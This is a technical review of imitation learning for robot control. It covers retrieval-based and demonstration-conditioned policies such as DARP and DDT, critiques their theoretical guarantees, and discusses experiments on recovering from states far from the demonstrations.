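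Researchers still disagree about whether demonstrations help such models control robots at all. Zhang and colleagues found no overall gain with GPT-6 Astra, but Liu and colleagues counter by citing four systems in which demonstrations raised success.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure how success changes with the distance from the current state to the nearest context demonstration, while holding the distance from the training data fixed. Moving the robot to increasingly unusual states would not isolate this effect, because both distances would grow together and the task might become harder.

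The simplest way to isolate the effect of distance is to keep the state fixed and change the demonstration. A researcher could rebuild one state by replaying actions, as in RoboRecover, and run the same frozen policy from it several times, using a different demonstration of the same task each time. Some demonstrations would pass close to the state and others far from it, while the training data and the difficulty of the state would be the same in every run. Each demonstration should be the near one for some states and the far one for others, so that a particularly clear recording doesn't distort the measured effect.

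*ICLR* already uses part of this design. For each unfamiliar LIBERO task, it pairs three demonstrations with 50 starting arrangements, giving 150 runs. It reports average success, but sorting such runs by distance from the demonstration would give a first version of the curve. At a success rate near 50%, 150 independent runs have a margin of error of about eight points, so each distance range would need at least 150 runs.

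For a single-task retrieval policy, a researcher could separate distance from the training data from distance to the retrievable recordings by training on all the recordings and then hiding nearby ones from the lookup. This is impossible with Retrieve and Play because it has no trained part.

Distance from the demonstrations is better measured with physical quantities, such as the position and orientation of each object relative to the gripper, than in the policy's own embedding. If the encoder wrongly places a far state near a demonstrated one, the distance in the embedding will also be small, which hides the error. The measurement should include orientation because position alone does not distinguish an upright bottle from a fallen one.

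Two controls would help to interpret the curve. The first is to run the policy with only a written instruction, as in ICLWorld, to measure how well it does without any demonstration. If it succeeded less often with a distant demonstration, the demonstration would be hurting performance. The second is to record which demonstrated state the policy matched, which would help to separate failures caused by bad matches from those caused by clumsy movements.

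Existing experiments provide parts of such a curve. When Li and colleagues started π₀.₅ 30 steps before the marked point, its success on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. Liu and colleagues restarted GR00T from states saved every 20 steps along one failed episode, and it completed the task only from the first two. Both tests show success falling as a deviation develops, but neither policy was conditioned on a demonstration. Pfeifer and colleagues did study demonstration-conditioned policies, analyzing how retrieval policies diverge from their demonstrations. *The Imitator Game*, which ICLWorld describes as its closest related work, tests robots that imitate human videos, with four levels of difference between the filmed scene and the robot's own.

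The RICL experiment that crossed familiar and held-out tasks with right and wrong demonstrations varied both factors separately, but each had only two settings.

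## Combining actions from locally similar states

Averaging several neighbours' actions is less noisy than copying one, but it does not account for how the current state differs from the recorded ones. A network that also receives the difference between each neighbour and the current state can adjust the neighbour's action to suit the current state. Both approaches have outperformed behaviour cloning, but most of the evidence comes from states on or slightly off the demonstrated path.

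### Averaging and counting neighbours' actions

VINN, the kernel-weighted average of Pari and colleagues, opened cabinet doors more often than behaviour cloning when both used the same image embeddings and the same 71 demonstrations. VINN succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, and the cloned policy in 16. With the signs and the handle covered, VINN succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the cloned policy in one.

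Policies with similar errors on recorded data performed very differently on the robot. On held-out door recordings, VINN's mean squared error was 0.092. The same lookup with general-purpose embeddings scored 0.098 but never opened a door. Pari and colleagues suspect that such policies differ in how well they correct earlier mistakes, an ability that recordings of an expert rarely test. Their robot started about 15 cm from the door, shifted sideways by at most 5 cm, so the mistakes it recovered from were probably small.

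When actions are discrete, such as "turn left" or "move forward", a policy can count them instead of averaging. Malato and Hautamäki (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies*, add such a count to a policy that has already learned by imitation. At each step, their method finds the k expert states whose embeddings are closest to the current one and counts how often the expert took each action. If π_i is the trained policy's probability for action i and c_i is the count, the method computes

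α_i = kπ_i + c_i.

These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The method draws one set from it and then draws an action from that set. On average, action i has probability

α_i / 2k = ½π_i + ½(c_i/k).

Suppose the trained policy assigns a 90% probability to turning left and 5% each to turning right and moving forward, while the action was forward in seven of the ten neighbouring states and left in the other three. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 60% for left, 37.5% for forward and 2.5% for right.

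The neighbours get half of the weight however far away they are, so in a state far from every demonstration, irrelevant recordings have as much influence as perfect matches do elsewhere. Malato and Hautamäki leave weighting the neighbours by relevance for future work.

Counting the neighbours' actions avoids the error of averaging left and right into straight ahead. If half of the neighbours turned left at a wall and half turned right, the trained policy's preference breaks the tie. But evenly split neighbours correct the policy very little. Malato and Hautamäki use this to explain why one version of their method often did best in mazes when it used only a few neighbours.

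The method matched or improved the underlying policy's average reward on all ten tasks tested in MiniWorld, a set of simple 3D rooms and mazes, with 20 human demonstrations per task. However, a simpler method that copies a whole stretch of the expert's actions generally did better. More demonstrations didn't clearly help. In one maze, the success rate of the better version moved between 39% and 56%, with no steady trend, as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 150.

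### Adjusting each neighbour's action

Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies, or DARP, is the method that Pfeifer and colleagues developed to combine retrieval with a trained network. For a query state s_q, DARP retrieves the k nearest demonstrated states. For each neighbour s_i, it computes the *difference vector* Δ_i = s_i − s_q, which points from the current state to the neighbour. A network f takes the neighbour's state, the expert's action there and the difference vector, and proposes an action for the current state. DARP then averages the proposals:

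π(s_q, D) = (1/k) Σ f(s_i, a_i, Δ_i).

Training uses only the demonstrations. Each demonstrated state serves in turn as the query, and training minimises

Σ |π(s_q, D) − a_q|²,

where a_q is the expert's action in that state. The loss applies to the average, so a single proposal doesn't have to be a good action by itself.

An average doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, so averaging avoids REGENT's sensitivity to list order. Pfeifer and colleagues also built a version that combines the proposals with a Set Transformer, an attention network whose output is the same for any order of its inputs. This version can output a distribution with several peaks, for tasks where different actions are equally valid.

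DARP chooses neighbours by comparing recent histories as well as current states. Let s_(q,−n) be the agent's state n steps ago, and let s_(j,t−n) be the state n steps before moment t in demonstration j. The distance is

d = Σ |s_(q,−n) − s_(j,t−n)| · e^(−γn), summed over n = 0, …, ℓ − 1.

The constant ℓ sets how many states the comparison includes, and a larger γ gives more weight to the latest ones. The history can be used to distinguish, for example, a gripper moving down to a cube from one at the same height moving back up.

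The benefit of the difference vector is clearest when the expert corrects deviations. Suppose an expert follows a horizontal line and moves halfway back to it at every step. At height y above the line, the vertical part of the action is −0.5y. The demonstrations cover heights from −2 to 2. An agent at height 3 should move down by 1.5, but a weighted average of recorded actions can't move it down by more than 1.

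DARP can do better at height 3. The nearest neighbour, at height 2, has a vertical action of −1, and the vertical part of its difference vector is also −1. If the network has learned the rule "neighbour's action plus half the difference", it outputs −1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5, which is correct. The training data contained no state at height 3, but it contained states at height 2 and pairs of states one unit apart.

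### Why averaging might make a policy smoother

Behaviour cloning fits the expert's actions only at demonstrated states, so the policy's output can swing widely between them. Pfeifer and colleagues argue that DARP reduces these swings. They start from a policy called MRIL, which has no retrieval step but pays a penalty in training when it gives different actions to neighbouring states:

loss = E|f(s) − a|² + λ · E[Σ w_i |f(s) − f(s_i)|²].

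The sum runs over the neighbours of s, closer neighbours get a larger weight w_i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty has a simple form on a graph. Each demonstrated state is a node, and an edge of weight W_ij connects neighbours i and j. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the total edge weight at each node. The *graph Laplacian* is L = D − W. If the action is a single number and f lists the policy's output at every node, the penalty is proportional to

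fᵀLf = ½ Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)².

A standard rescaling of L gives eigenvalues μ between 0 and 2. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of actions across the graph, and μ is larger for patterns that change more sharply between neighbours. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty multiplies each pattern in the expert's actions by 1/(1 + λμ). Replacing each node's value with the average of its neighbours' values multiplies each pattern by 1 − μ.

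| μ | Penalty with λ = 1: 1/(1 + μ) | Averaging: 1 − μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

The two columns nearly agree when μ is small. Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that averaging has the same effect as a penalty with λ of about 1, without a parameter to tune, and that it suppresses sharp patterns even more strongly. The claim about sharp patterns holds only up to μ = √2 (about 1.41). For example, μ = 2 when four states form a ring and the expert's actions alternate between +1 and −1. Both neighbours of each state then have the opposite action, so averaging reverses the pattern without shrinking it. Such patterns are probably rare when each state has hundreds of overlapping neighbours.

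A more serious gap in the argument is that the penalty's factor shrinks patterns in the expert's actions, while the averaging factor shrinks patterns in the network's proposals, which training can change to compensate. In the ring, the network can learn to propose −1 at each state where the expert's action is +1, and +1 where it is −1. The average then reproduces the expert's alternating actions exactly.

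The theorem also covers only a simpler network whose sole input is the neighbour's state. DARP's network can recover the current state by subtraction, since s_q = s_i − Δ_i. Its output could therefore depend on the current state alone, in which case all k proposals would be identical and their average would be no smoother than any cloned policy. DARP's design may encourage smoothness during training, but it doesn't enforce it.

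### Where the proof needs nearby data

Most of the argument concerns the demonstrated states themselves. They are the only nodes in the graph, so the two factors describe what happens at those nodes and not at a new query state. As the number of demonstrated states grows, the penalty approaches a multiple of

∫ |∇f(s)|² p(s)² ds,

where p(s) is the density of demonstrated states and ∇f measures how steeply the action changes. Where p(s) is zero, the policy can change as steeply as it likes at no cost.

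The claim about compounding error also depends on nearby data. If e_t is the distance between the agent and the expert at step t, the proof in the appendix starts from

e_(t+1) ≤ L_s e_t + L_a |f(s_t) − f*(s*_t)|.

Here f* is the expert's policy, s*_t is the expert's state, and L_s and L_a limit how strongly the next state responds to changes in the state and the action. The proof then takes the learned policy's error at s_t to be on the order of h², where h is the radius of the neighbourhood used for smoothing. This standard result for local regression requires data within that radius. Pfeifer and colleagues set h to the median distance between a demonstrated state and its k-th nearest neighbour. A far state may have no demonstrated state within that distance, and then the h² estimate doesn't apply.

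Even close to the data, the inequality does not fully support Pfeifer and colleagues' conclusion that a cloned policy's deviation grows linearly with time and a smoothed policy's grows more slowly. Smoothing only reduces the error that each step adds. Unless the system shrinks deviations by itself, the bound still grows at least linearly, though from a smaller starting error.

### Results close to ordinary conditions

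Pfeifer and colleagues' strongest results come from the simulated legged robots on which Retrieve and Play did badly. Each score is an average over 100 trials.

| Average score | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| REGENT | 1,819 | −302 | 507 | 170 |
| MRIL (smoothing penalty) | 2,794 | 3,869 | 4,371 | 702 |
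| DARP, plain average | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |
| DARP, Set Transformer | 2,966 | 4,064 | 4,752 | 3,418 |

MRIL's results are better evidence for smoothing than the theorem is. MRIL achieves about three-quarters of DARP's gain over behaviour cloning on Ant and Walker, and about two-fifths on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, it does worse than behaviour cloning while DARP scores five times as high, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

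DARP also did better on every manipulation task. The policies in this table received object positions or other compact state features rather than images.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DARP | Attempts per method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa: close a drawer | 54% | 85% | 100 |
| RoboCasa: close a microwave door | 29% | 45% | 100 |
| RoboCasa: turn off a stove | 28% | 43% | 100 |
| Robosuite: stack two cubes | 47% | 72% | 100 |
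| Robosuite: thread a needle through a ring | 37% | 63% | 100 |
| Robosuite: place a block on a peg | 46% | 62% | 100 |
| Real robot: screw a leg into a tabletop | 44% | 92% | 50 |

With DARP, the real robot succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts, up from 22 of 50. Accounting only for sampling error, the gain is between about 32 and 64 percentage points. Both policies in that test used a diffusion network, so DARP's advantage isn't limited to simple networks. In simulation with fewer demonstrations, DARP raised a diffusion policy's success at stacking from 52% to 82%, over 50 attempts each.

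DARP's average lead on the three Robosuite tasks was larger with images, at about 35 points when the policies received image embeddings from R3M, a pretrained vision network, and about 22 when they received compact states. Retrieval added little delay. With 500 neighbours, DARP took 4.4 milliseconds per step on the stacking task, compared with 1.4 for behaviour cloning.

The absolute scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the training length and retrieval settings. When they chose by prediction error on held-out demonstrations, DARP scored 806 on Hopper and behaviour cloning scored 507. On stacking, success fell to 31% for DARP and 12% for behaviour cloning. DARP still did better on both tasks, but an engineer who can't test many settings on the task itself should expect scores closer to these.

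### What the difference vectors contribute

Pfeifer and colleagues removed parts of DARP one at a time on the stacking task, with 100 attempts per version. Choosing neighbours at random or replacing the difference vector with the current state hurt performance badly, while leaving out the neighbours' actions mattered less. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, the paper's chart shows success rates of 85% for the full method, 59% with random neighbours, 47% without difference vectors and 53% for behaviour cloning. These values are uncertain because the paper's main results give the full method 72% on the same task.

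The poor result without difference vectors is surprising, because the network still has both the neighbour's state and the current state, and could learn to subtract one from the other. The advantage of difference vectors must therefore come from how easily the network learns and generalises. Different pairs of states can share the same difference vector, so the network can apply a correction learned in one part of the task to another.

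The number of neighbours, k, also matters. On stacking, DARP did poorly with a few neighbours and best with about 500 of the 4,200 demonstrated states. As k approached the size of the whole dataset, the success rate settled just above that of behaviour cloning. A large k also exposes the network to longer difference vectors during training, which may partly explain why 500 neighbours worked better than ten.

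### Familiar differences in unfamiliar states

Overall success rates don't show whether DARP helps off the demonstrated path, so Pfeifer and colleagues examined six episodes, from stacking and Hopper, in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. They found the step at which the two policies' rewards began to differ, then estimated how likely the state and its difference vectors were under the training data. They called a state or difference vector unfamiliar if its likelihood was below the 1st percentile of training values. In all six episodes, the state was unfamiliar but the difference vectors were not.

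This pattern fits the example of the expert who moves halfway back to the line, where an agent at height 3 was in a new state but had a familiar difference from its neighbour. It is still weak evidence of a cause. The six episodes exclude every case in which DARP failed, and a state just outside the data will usually have short, ordinary differences from its neighbours whichever policy is acting. Pfeifer and colleagues themselves claim an advantage only in "slightly out-of-distribution states". (An animation on their project page shows DARP drifting and returning to the path, but no trained policy produced it.)

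An experiment in the appendix tests recovery more directly. The researchers let a cloned policy run towards failure and, every ten steps, copied the simulation and let DARP take over in the copy. DARP could recover from the cloned policy's mistakes and still score highly when it took over as late as about halfway through the stacking episode and about 80% of the way through the Hopper episode. The paper doesn't report how far each state was from the demonstrations, and by the later steps the task may have been impossible for any policy.

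In the earlier straight-line example, DARP would have no such advantage. All differences between the five demonstrated states are horizontal and at most 4 units long. For an agent ten units above the path, every difference vector has a vertical component of −10, so the differences are as unfamiliar as the state. Even half a unit above the path, the difference vectors would point in directions that never appeared in training.

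The vertical input is zero in every training example, so the first-layer weights attached to it receive no gradient. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. At a height of 10, the network multiplies these arbitrary weights by 10, so the error can be large.

Averaging the proposals wouldn't remove this error. If each of k proposals has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

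σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging the actions proposed from 500 neighbours reduces the error variance to 0.2% of its original value if the errors are independent, but only to about 90% if their correlation is 0.9. High correlation is likely in a state far from every demonstration, because one network produces all the proposals and their difference vectors are nearly the same.

More varied demonstrations would help only up to a point. An agent imitating the expert who moves halfway back to the line should move down by 6 from height 12. The learned rule would give this answer if it held at any distance, but the largest vertical difference in training was 4, and a network that fits the rule up to 4 may not follow it at 10. Difference vectors also cannot distinguish the two systems from Simchowitz and colleagues, because both systems have identical demonstrations.

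### When recombination is reliable

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a model can provably handle a new combination of familiar parts. It rewrites a prediction h(x) as a function of the difference x − x′ and the *anchor* x′, a training input used for comparison. The possible combinations form a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor. Training fills some of the cells, and a new input may correspond to an empty one.

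Without further assumptions, the empty cell could hold any value. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that each entry is a dot product u(x − x′)·v(x′) of two vectors with a fixed, usually small number of coordinates. With one coordinate each, a table whose first row is 2 and 4 and whose second row starts with 3 must end with 6. The training data must also be varied enough to determine the vectors. If so, and if the training error is small enough, the error on new combinations is at most the training error multiplied by

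κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

Here κ measures how well the training combinations cover the new ones, M is a limit on the size of the correct predictions, and σ² is small when the training data barely vary in some direction.

The rule "neighbour's action plus half the difference" has the required form, since a + 0.5Δ = (1, Δ)·(a, 0.5). But DARP doesn't require its network to have that form, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. DARP also always uses the nearest states as anchors, whereas Netanyahu and colleagues choose an anchor whose difference from the new input is close to one seen in training, even if another anchor is nearer. For the agent ten units above the straight path, the difference from every anchor is unlike those seen in training, so neither method can recombine familiar anchors and differences.

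*Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) introduces COCOA, a method for reinforcement learning from recorded data that trains a separate policy to find suitable anchors. COCOA first learns a model that predicts which state came before a given state and action. It then uses this model to generate short paths that start at recorded states and lead away from the data. The anchor-finding policy learns how to return to the data by training on these paths in reverse.

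When the agent acts, COCOA predicts a few steps of this return, without carrying them out, and uses the last predicted state as the anchor. Limiting the number of steps keeps the difference between the current state and the anchor within a familiar range. Adding COCOA to four existing algorithms generally improved their scores on 12 simulated locomotion tasks, and learned anchors worked better than anchors chosen by a simple rule. But both the imagined paths and the return depend on models trained only on the recorded data. Far from those data, a few predicted steps may not reach a recorded state, and the models' predictions may be wrong.

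### Conflicting actions and the choice of distance

DARP handles conflicting neighbours better than averaging their actions does, because each proposal can differ from the action the expert took. Two states on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but require opposite movements. The network receives the neighbour's position and the difference vector, which together determine which side of the wall the agent is on. Pfeifer and colleagues built a maze with many such places, and DARP reached the goal in 57% of 100 attempts, compared with 25% for behaviour cloning.

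When several actions are valid in the same state, a plain average of the proposals can still fall between them. In Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, DARP therefore used the Set Transformer to predict a mixture of several bell curves over actions. It averaged a score of 70 over 100 trials, compared with 48 for behaviour cloning. However, the Set Transformer scored lower than plain averaging on all four of the legged robots.

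The distance formula seems to affect DARP's performance less than the information it compares. With R3M embeddings on the stacking task, DARP succeeded in 75% of attempts with Euclidean distance and 70% with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. Both formulas used the same embedding, so the test doesn't show how DARP would perform if the embedding missed something important, such as whether the gripper was holding the cube.

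In tests of 50 attempts per setting on that task, DARP did worse than behaviour cloning when its distance included little or no history. The behaviour-cloning policy received only the current state, so some of DARP's lead may come from using past states rather than from combining neighbours. A cloned policy with access to the same history would have been a fairer comparison.

The history also affects which neighbours DARP finds when the agent leaves the path. If an object slips from the gripper, the states from just before the slip still resemble the demonstration and can keep the match at the right stage of the task for a few steps. After a slow drift, every state in the window may be off the path, in which case the history no longer helps to find the right stage.

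## Training a policy to return to the demonstration

Difference vectors can help a policy that is slightly off the demonstrated path, but they give it no practice in returning from farther away. To practise, the policy needs states off the path and evidence about which actions work there, and clean demonstrations contain neither. Reinforcement learning supplies both, because the policy tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. This requires a simulator, or a robot that can fail without serious harm.

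### Why cloning cannot teach recovery

Because the expert never leaves the path, a cloned policy has the same training error whether it would return, stop or drive on.

Although one-shot imitators such as Duan's have a demonstration in the context, their query states in training still come from an expert's path, so the network is trained to find its place in a demonstration but not to return to one. Adding noise to the expert's actions helps only in the states the noise leads to, and DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches.

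Returning to the demonstration is a similar skill in many tasks. A driver who has swerved round a truck rejoins any route in much the same way. A policy could therefore practise returning on many training tasks, then apply the skill to a new demonstration.

### Practising on many tasks

Deep Demonstration Tracing, or DDT, is the full method that Chen and colleagues built around the demonstration transformer. It needs a set of training tasks, a simulator of each and a demonstration of each. One round of training goes as follows:

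1. Pick a training task and its demonstration.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with that demonstration as context.
3. Store every step, its reward and the demonstration in a memory of past experience.
4. Update the policy on a sample from that memory.

The update uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward after an action. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted reward, while a bonus for randomness keeps it trying alternatives. After training, the policy takes a new demonstration as input and acts without further updates.

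Each episode starts at a random demonstrated state, displaced by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is tiny in a maze 24 units wide. The policy reaches more distant states only when an obstacle or its own bad actions take it there, which probably happens often early in training.

Reinforcement learning for demonstration-conditioned policies is older than DDT. *One-Shot High-Fidelity Imitation* (2018) used it to train a one-shot imitator. *Demonstration-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Few-Shot Imitation* (Dance, Perez and Cachet, 2021) generalised the approach as DCRL, in which a policy takes demonstrations as input and maximises its average reward over many training tasks. DCRL can improve on poor demonstrations and can use recordings without actions, but someone has to write a reward function for every training task. DDT needs only a signal for success or failure and derives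 the rest of the reward from the demonstration.

### A reward that goes flat far from the demonstration

Let s̄ be the expert state nearest to the agent's state s, and ā the expert's action there. DDT's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = 1 − min{ d(s̄, s)² + d(ā, a)² / exp(d(s̄, s)²), η } + αR_task(s, a).

The first distance penalises the agent for being away from the demonstration. The second penalises it for departing from the expert's action, and the exponential weakens that penalty as the agent gets farther from the demonstration, where copying the expert may be wrong. The constant η, which Chen and colleagues set to 2, caps the total penalty. R_task is positive when the agent completes the task, negative when it crashes and zero otherwise.

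In the straight-path example, the expert moves right. The table gives the reward, without the task term, for three actions at different heights above the path.

| Height above the path | Moving right | Moving down | Moving up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 2 or more | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Moving down never earns more immediate reward than moving up, because the reward depends on the current state and not on the next one. At height 1, the choice with the highest immediate reward is to copy the expert and stay off the path. Moving down loses 0.74 of reward on the first step but earns 1 on every later step, which makes up for the loss by the second step. The critic has to learn from experience that moving down earns more over time.

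From height 2 upwards, the reward is −1 whatever the agent does, which shows that the agent is lost but not which way to move. An agent at height 10 would have to make nine downward moves before its reward changed. Random movement would typically take about 300 steps to cover that distance, and episodes in Chen and colleagues' maze last at most 50. More plausibly, the policy learns to return from states near the path first, then from states farther away. Once the critic rates height 1 highly, moving there from height 2 becomes worthwhile, and so on.

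The cap deliberately creates a flat region in the reward, because without it the agent would earn more by reducing its straight-line distance to the nearest expert state, even if a wall stood between them. Removing the cap slowed learning in mazes without obstacles but led to similar final success. Removing the whole demonstration-based part of the reward also slowed learning.

The task term has to be large enough to keep the agent from crashing deliberately or waiting instead of finishing. In the maze, the agent gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for crashing. It loses at most 50 by staying lost for a whole episode, so it gains nothing by crashing to end the episode. Waiting beside an expert state, which earns up to 1 per step, is also no better than finishing. An earlier method, *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019), discourages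 waiting more directly by rewarding the agent for visiting demonstrated states in roughly the right order.

### When one demonstration is enough

Chen and colleagues call a set of tasks *recoverable* if a single policy β(a | s, g), which takes a state s and a goal state g, can always return to the demonstration. That is, for every task in the set, every demonstration of it and every state, β can reach some later demonstrated state in a finite number of steps.

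They prove that, for any recoverable set, one imitator policy can complete any task in the set from a single demonstration. The proof constructs this policy, which repeatedly finds a later demonstrated state that β can reach from the current state and runs β until the agent gets there. Each round ends further along the demonstration, so the agent eventually reaches the last state, where the task is complete.

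This proves that a suitable policy exists but does not show that DDT's training finds it. The proposition puts no limit on the number of training tasks or simulator steps, and a policy that returns to the demonstration in finite time may still take longer than the episode allows.

Most of the difficulty also lies in the assumption that β can return to the demonstration from every state in every task. Given such a β, the only remaining step is to chain its returns together. Chen and colleagues themselves describe a case in which no such β exists. A car is behind a wall, the only entrance could be at either end, and both ends are out of sight. The same view then requires a left turn in one car park and a right turn in another. A map would solve the problem by letting β plan a route.

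They argue that their own maze is recoverable because all its corridors connect. This guarantees that a route back exists, but the agent may be unable to tell which way it goes, because it sees at most five units in eight directions.

Similarly, no smooth β could work for both systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, because the two need opposite corrections in the same state. DDT can avoid this problem because its policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, as long as the simulator responds the way the real system does.

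### Results in the parking maze

The benchmark is a set of mazes representing car parks. An agent must reach a target that it can find only by using the demonstration, and up to four obstacles may appear on the demonstrated route. Chen and colleagues compared DDT with a cloned transformer, DCRL and CbMRL, which summarises the demonstration with a recurrent network and learns from the task reward alone. The table shows average success rates when the agent knows its coordinates.

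| Method | Training demonstrations | New demonstrations, no obstacles | New demonstrations, obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDT | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| DCRL | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| CbMRL | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Cloned transformer | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues report that success fell from the first column to the last by 15% for DDT, 20% for DCRL, 33% for CbMRL and 52% for the cloned transformer. The CbMRL figure is wrong, because a fall from 0.62 to 0.36 is 42%, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.

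A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the first column already averages tasks with and without obstacles, so the drop mixes the effect of obstacles with that of new demonstrations. It is fairer to compare the last two columns, where DDT loses 13% and DCRL loses 8%. DDT still succeeds far more often, but these results don't show that it withstands obstacles better than DCRL. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the agents in mazes with obstacles could see five units instead of 1.5 and trained for longer.

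The "unforeseen" obstacles were absent from the demonstration, but the reinforcement learners had met many of them in training because Chen and colleagues treat them as randomness in the simulator. The cloned transformer had learned from recordings that contained no obstacles.

The gap between DCRL and the cloned transformer is the best evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps, since both use a standard transformer of the same size. Even without obstacles, DCRL succeeded more than twice as often. Much of that lead came from tasks in a single familiar maze, where DCRL scored 0.93 on new demonstrations and the cloned transformer scored 0.16. On new mazes, DCRL scored 0.46 and the cloned transformer scored 0.32.

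An appendix compares DDT with two methods that need no training, again on new mazes. One replays the demonstrated actions in order, regardless of the current state. The other copies the action from the nearest demonstrated state.

| Setting | Blind replay | Nearest state | DDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates, no obstacles | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates, obstacles | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
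| No coordinates, no obstacles | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| No coordinates, obstacles | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Nearest-state copying did worse than blind replay in every setting, so matching to the wrong state can be worse than not matching at all. Blind replay also beat all three learned baselines on new mazes without obstacles when the baselines had their coordinates, which suggests those baselines are weak. DDT barely beat replay when it had no coordinates and the mazes had no obstacles. An agent that can't tell where it is has little basis for matching its state to the demonstration or returning to it.

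Chen and colleagues also moved the starting position away from the demonstration in 100 new mazes without obstacles. This is the closest they come to a direct test of states far from the demonstration. DDT's success held up for offsets within 2.4 units, then fell almost linearly as the range grew. The corridors are two units wide, so a larger offset can put a wall between the agent and the path. Each range also included smaller offsets, so success at a given distance probably falls faster than the curve shows.

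### Dropped objects on Meta-World

In three of the four Meta-World tasks, a script tried to open the gripper after the arm lifted an object. In the fourth, sweeping, it replaced the arm's movements with random ones half the time. Each policy trained on 60 demonstrations per task. With disturbances and unseen demonstrations, DDT averaged 0.61, DCRL 0.12, CbMRL 0.10 and the cloned transformer 0.

| Task, with unseen demonstrations | DDT, undisturbed | DDT, disturbed | Best baseline, disturbed |
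| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Placing an object in a hole | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Sweeping | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

DDT's lead is large on average but narrow on the shelf task. In two tasks, DDT did slightly better with disturbances than without, so differences of several points may be noise. The cloned transformer's score of zero is weak evidence about recovery, because it averaged only 0.11 on unseen demonstrations even without disturbances. The results for DCRL and CbMRL are more informative. With disturbances, they kept only roughly a quarter to a third of their original scores of 0.37 and 0.39. Both had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so that alone was evidently not enough here.

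DDT needs a simulator for every training task, and its maze policies trained for between one and five million steps. More demonstrations improved its success on new mazes but slowed early learning. Once trained, DDT needs only one demonstration and no practice for a new task within its range. The alternatives below use fewer simulators or none, but each trains an ordinary policy for a single task and uses demonstrations only as training data.

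### Learning from recordings that lead back

An archive of mediocre recordings can replace a simulator. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine a few expert demonstrations with many recordings of unknown and possibly very poor quality. Their method, ILID, selects archived actions by the states they lead to, whereas earlier methods kept the actions that resembled the expert's.

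Suppose a random agent in the straight-path example moved from (2,2) to (2,1) and then to (2,0). The expert never visited the first two states and never moved down. But the sequence ends on the path, so ILID keeps both downward moves as training examples.

To find sequences that lead to expert states, ILID trains a classifier to distinguish expert states from the rest. Whenever the classifier finds an expert-like state in the archive, ILID keeps up to K of the steps before it. ILID then clones the expert's actions on the demonstrated path and uses the kept actions only off that path. Without this separation, poor actions recorded in expert states interfered with learning. Performance rose with K and then levelled off.

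Yue and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified case with predictable dynamics, in which the extra recordings lead from a starting state to the expert's path in one step. Over an episode of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected loss relative to the expert is at most

Hε₀ + (δ + 1)√(ε_E(1 − ε_S)).

Here ε_E is the probability that a starting state is missing from the expert data, ε_S the probability that it is missing from the extra recordings, and ε₀ the probability that it is missing from both. The constant δ is the largest difference between the expert's total rewards from different starting states.

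For example, let H = 100 and δ = 5, and suppose the expert data miss 20% of starting states and the extra recordings independently miss 10%. Then ε₀ is 2%, and the bound is 2 + 6 × 0.42, or about 4.5. A cloned policy that lost everything when it started in the missing 20% of states would lose 20. The loss grows with episode length only for starting states missing from both datasets.

The experiments used 1,000 imperfect recordings per task. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for the expert.

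| Task (number of expert recordings) | Cloning the expert data | Cloning all data | Best other method | ILID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (1) | −15.6 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 62.7 |
| Hopper (1) | 16.7 | 7.7 | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| Medium maze for a four-legged robot (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 64.6 |
| Hammering with a robot hand (10) | 4.5 | 0.2 | 15.3 | 51.0 |
| Lifting an object, from images (25) | 48.5 | 28.9 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

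ILID scored highest on 20 of 21 tasks, all except Hopper. Cloning all the data often did worse than cloning only the expert data, so the benefit comes from choosing the right recordings rather than using more of them.

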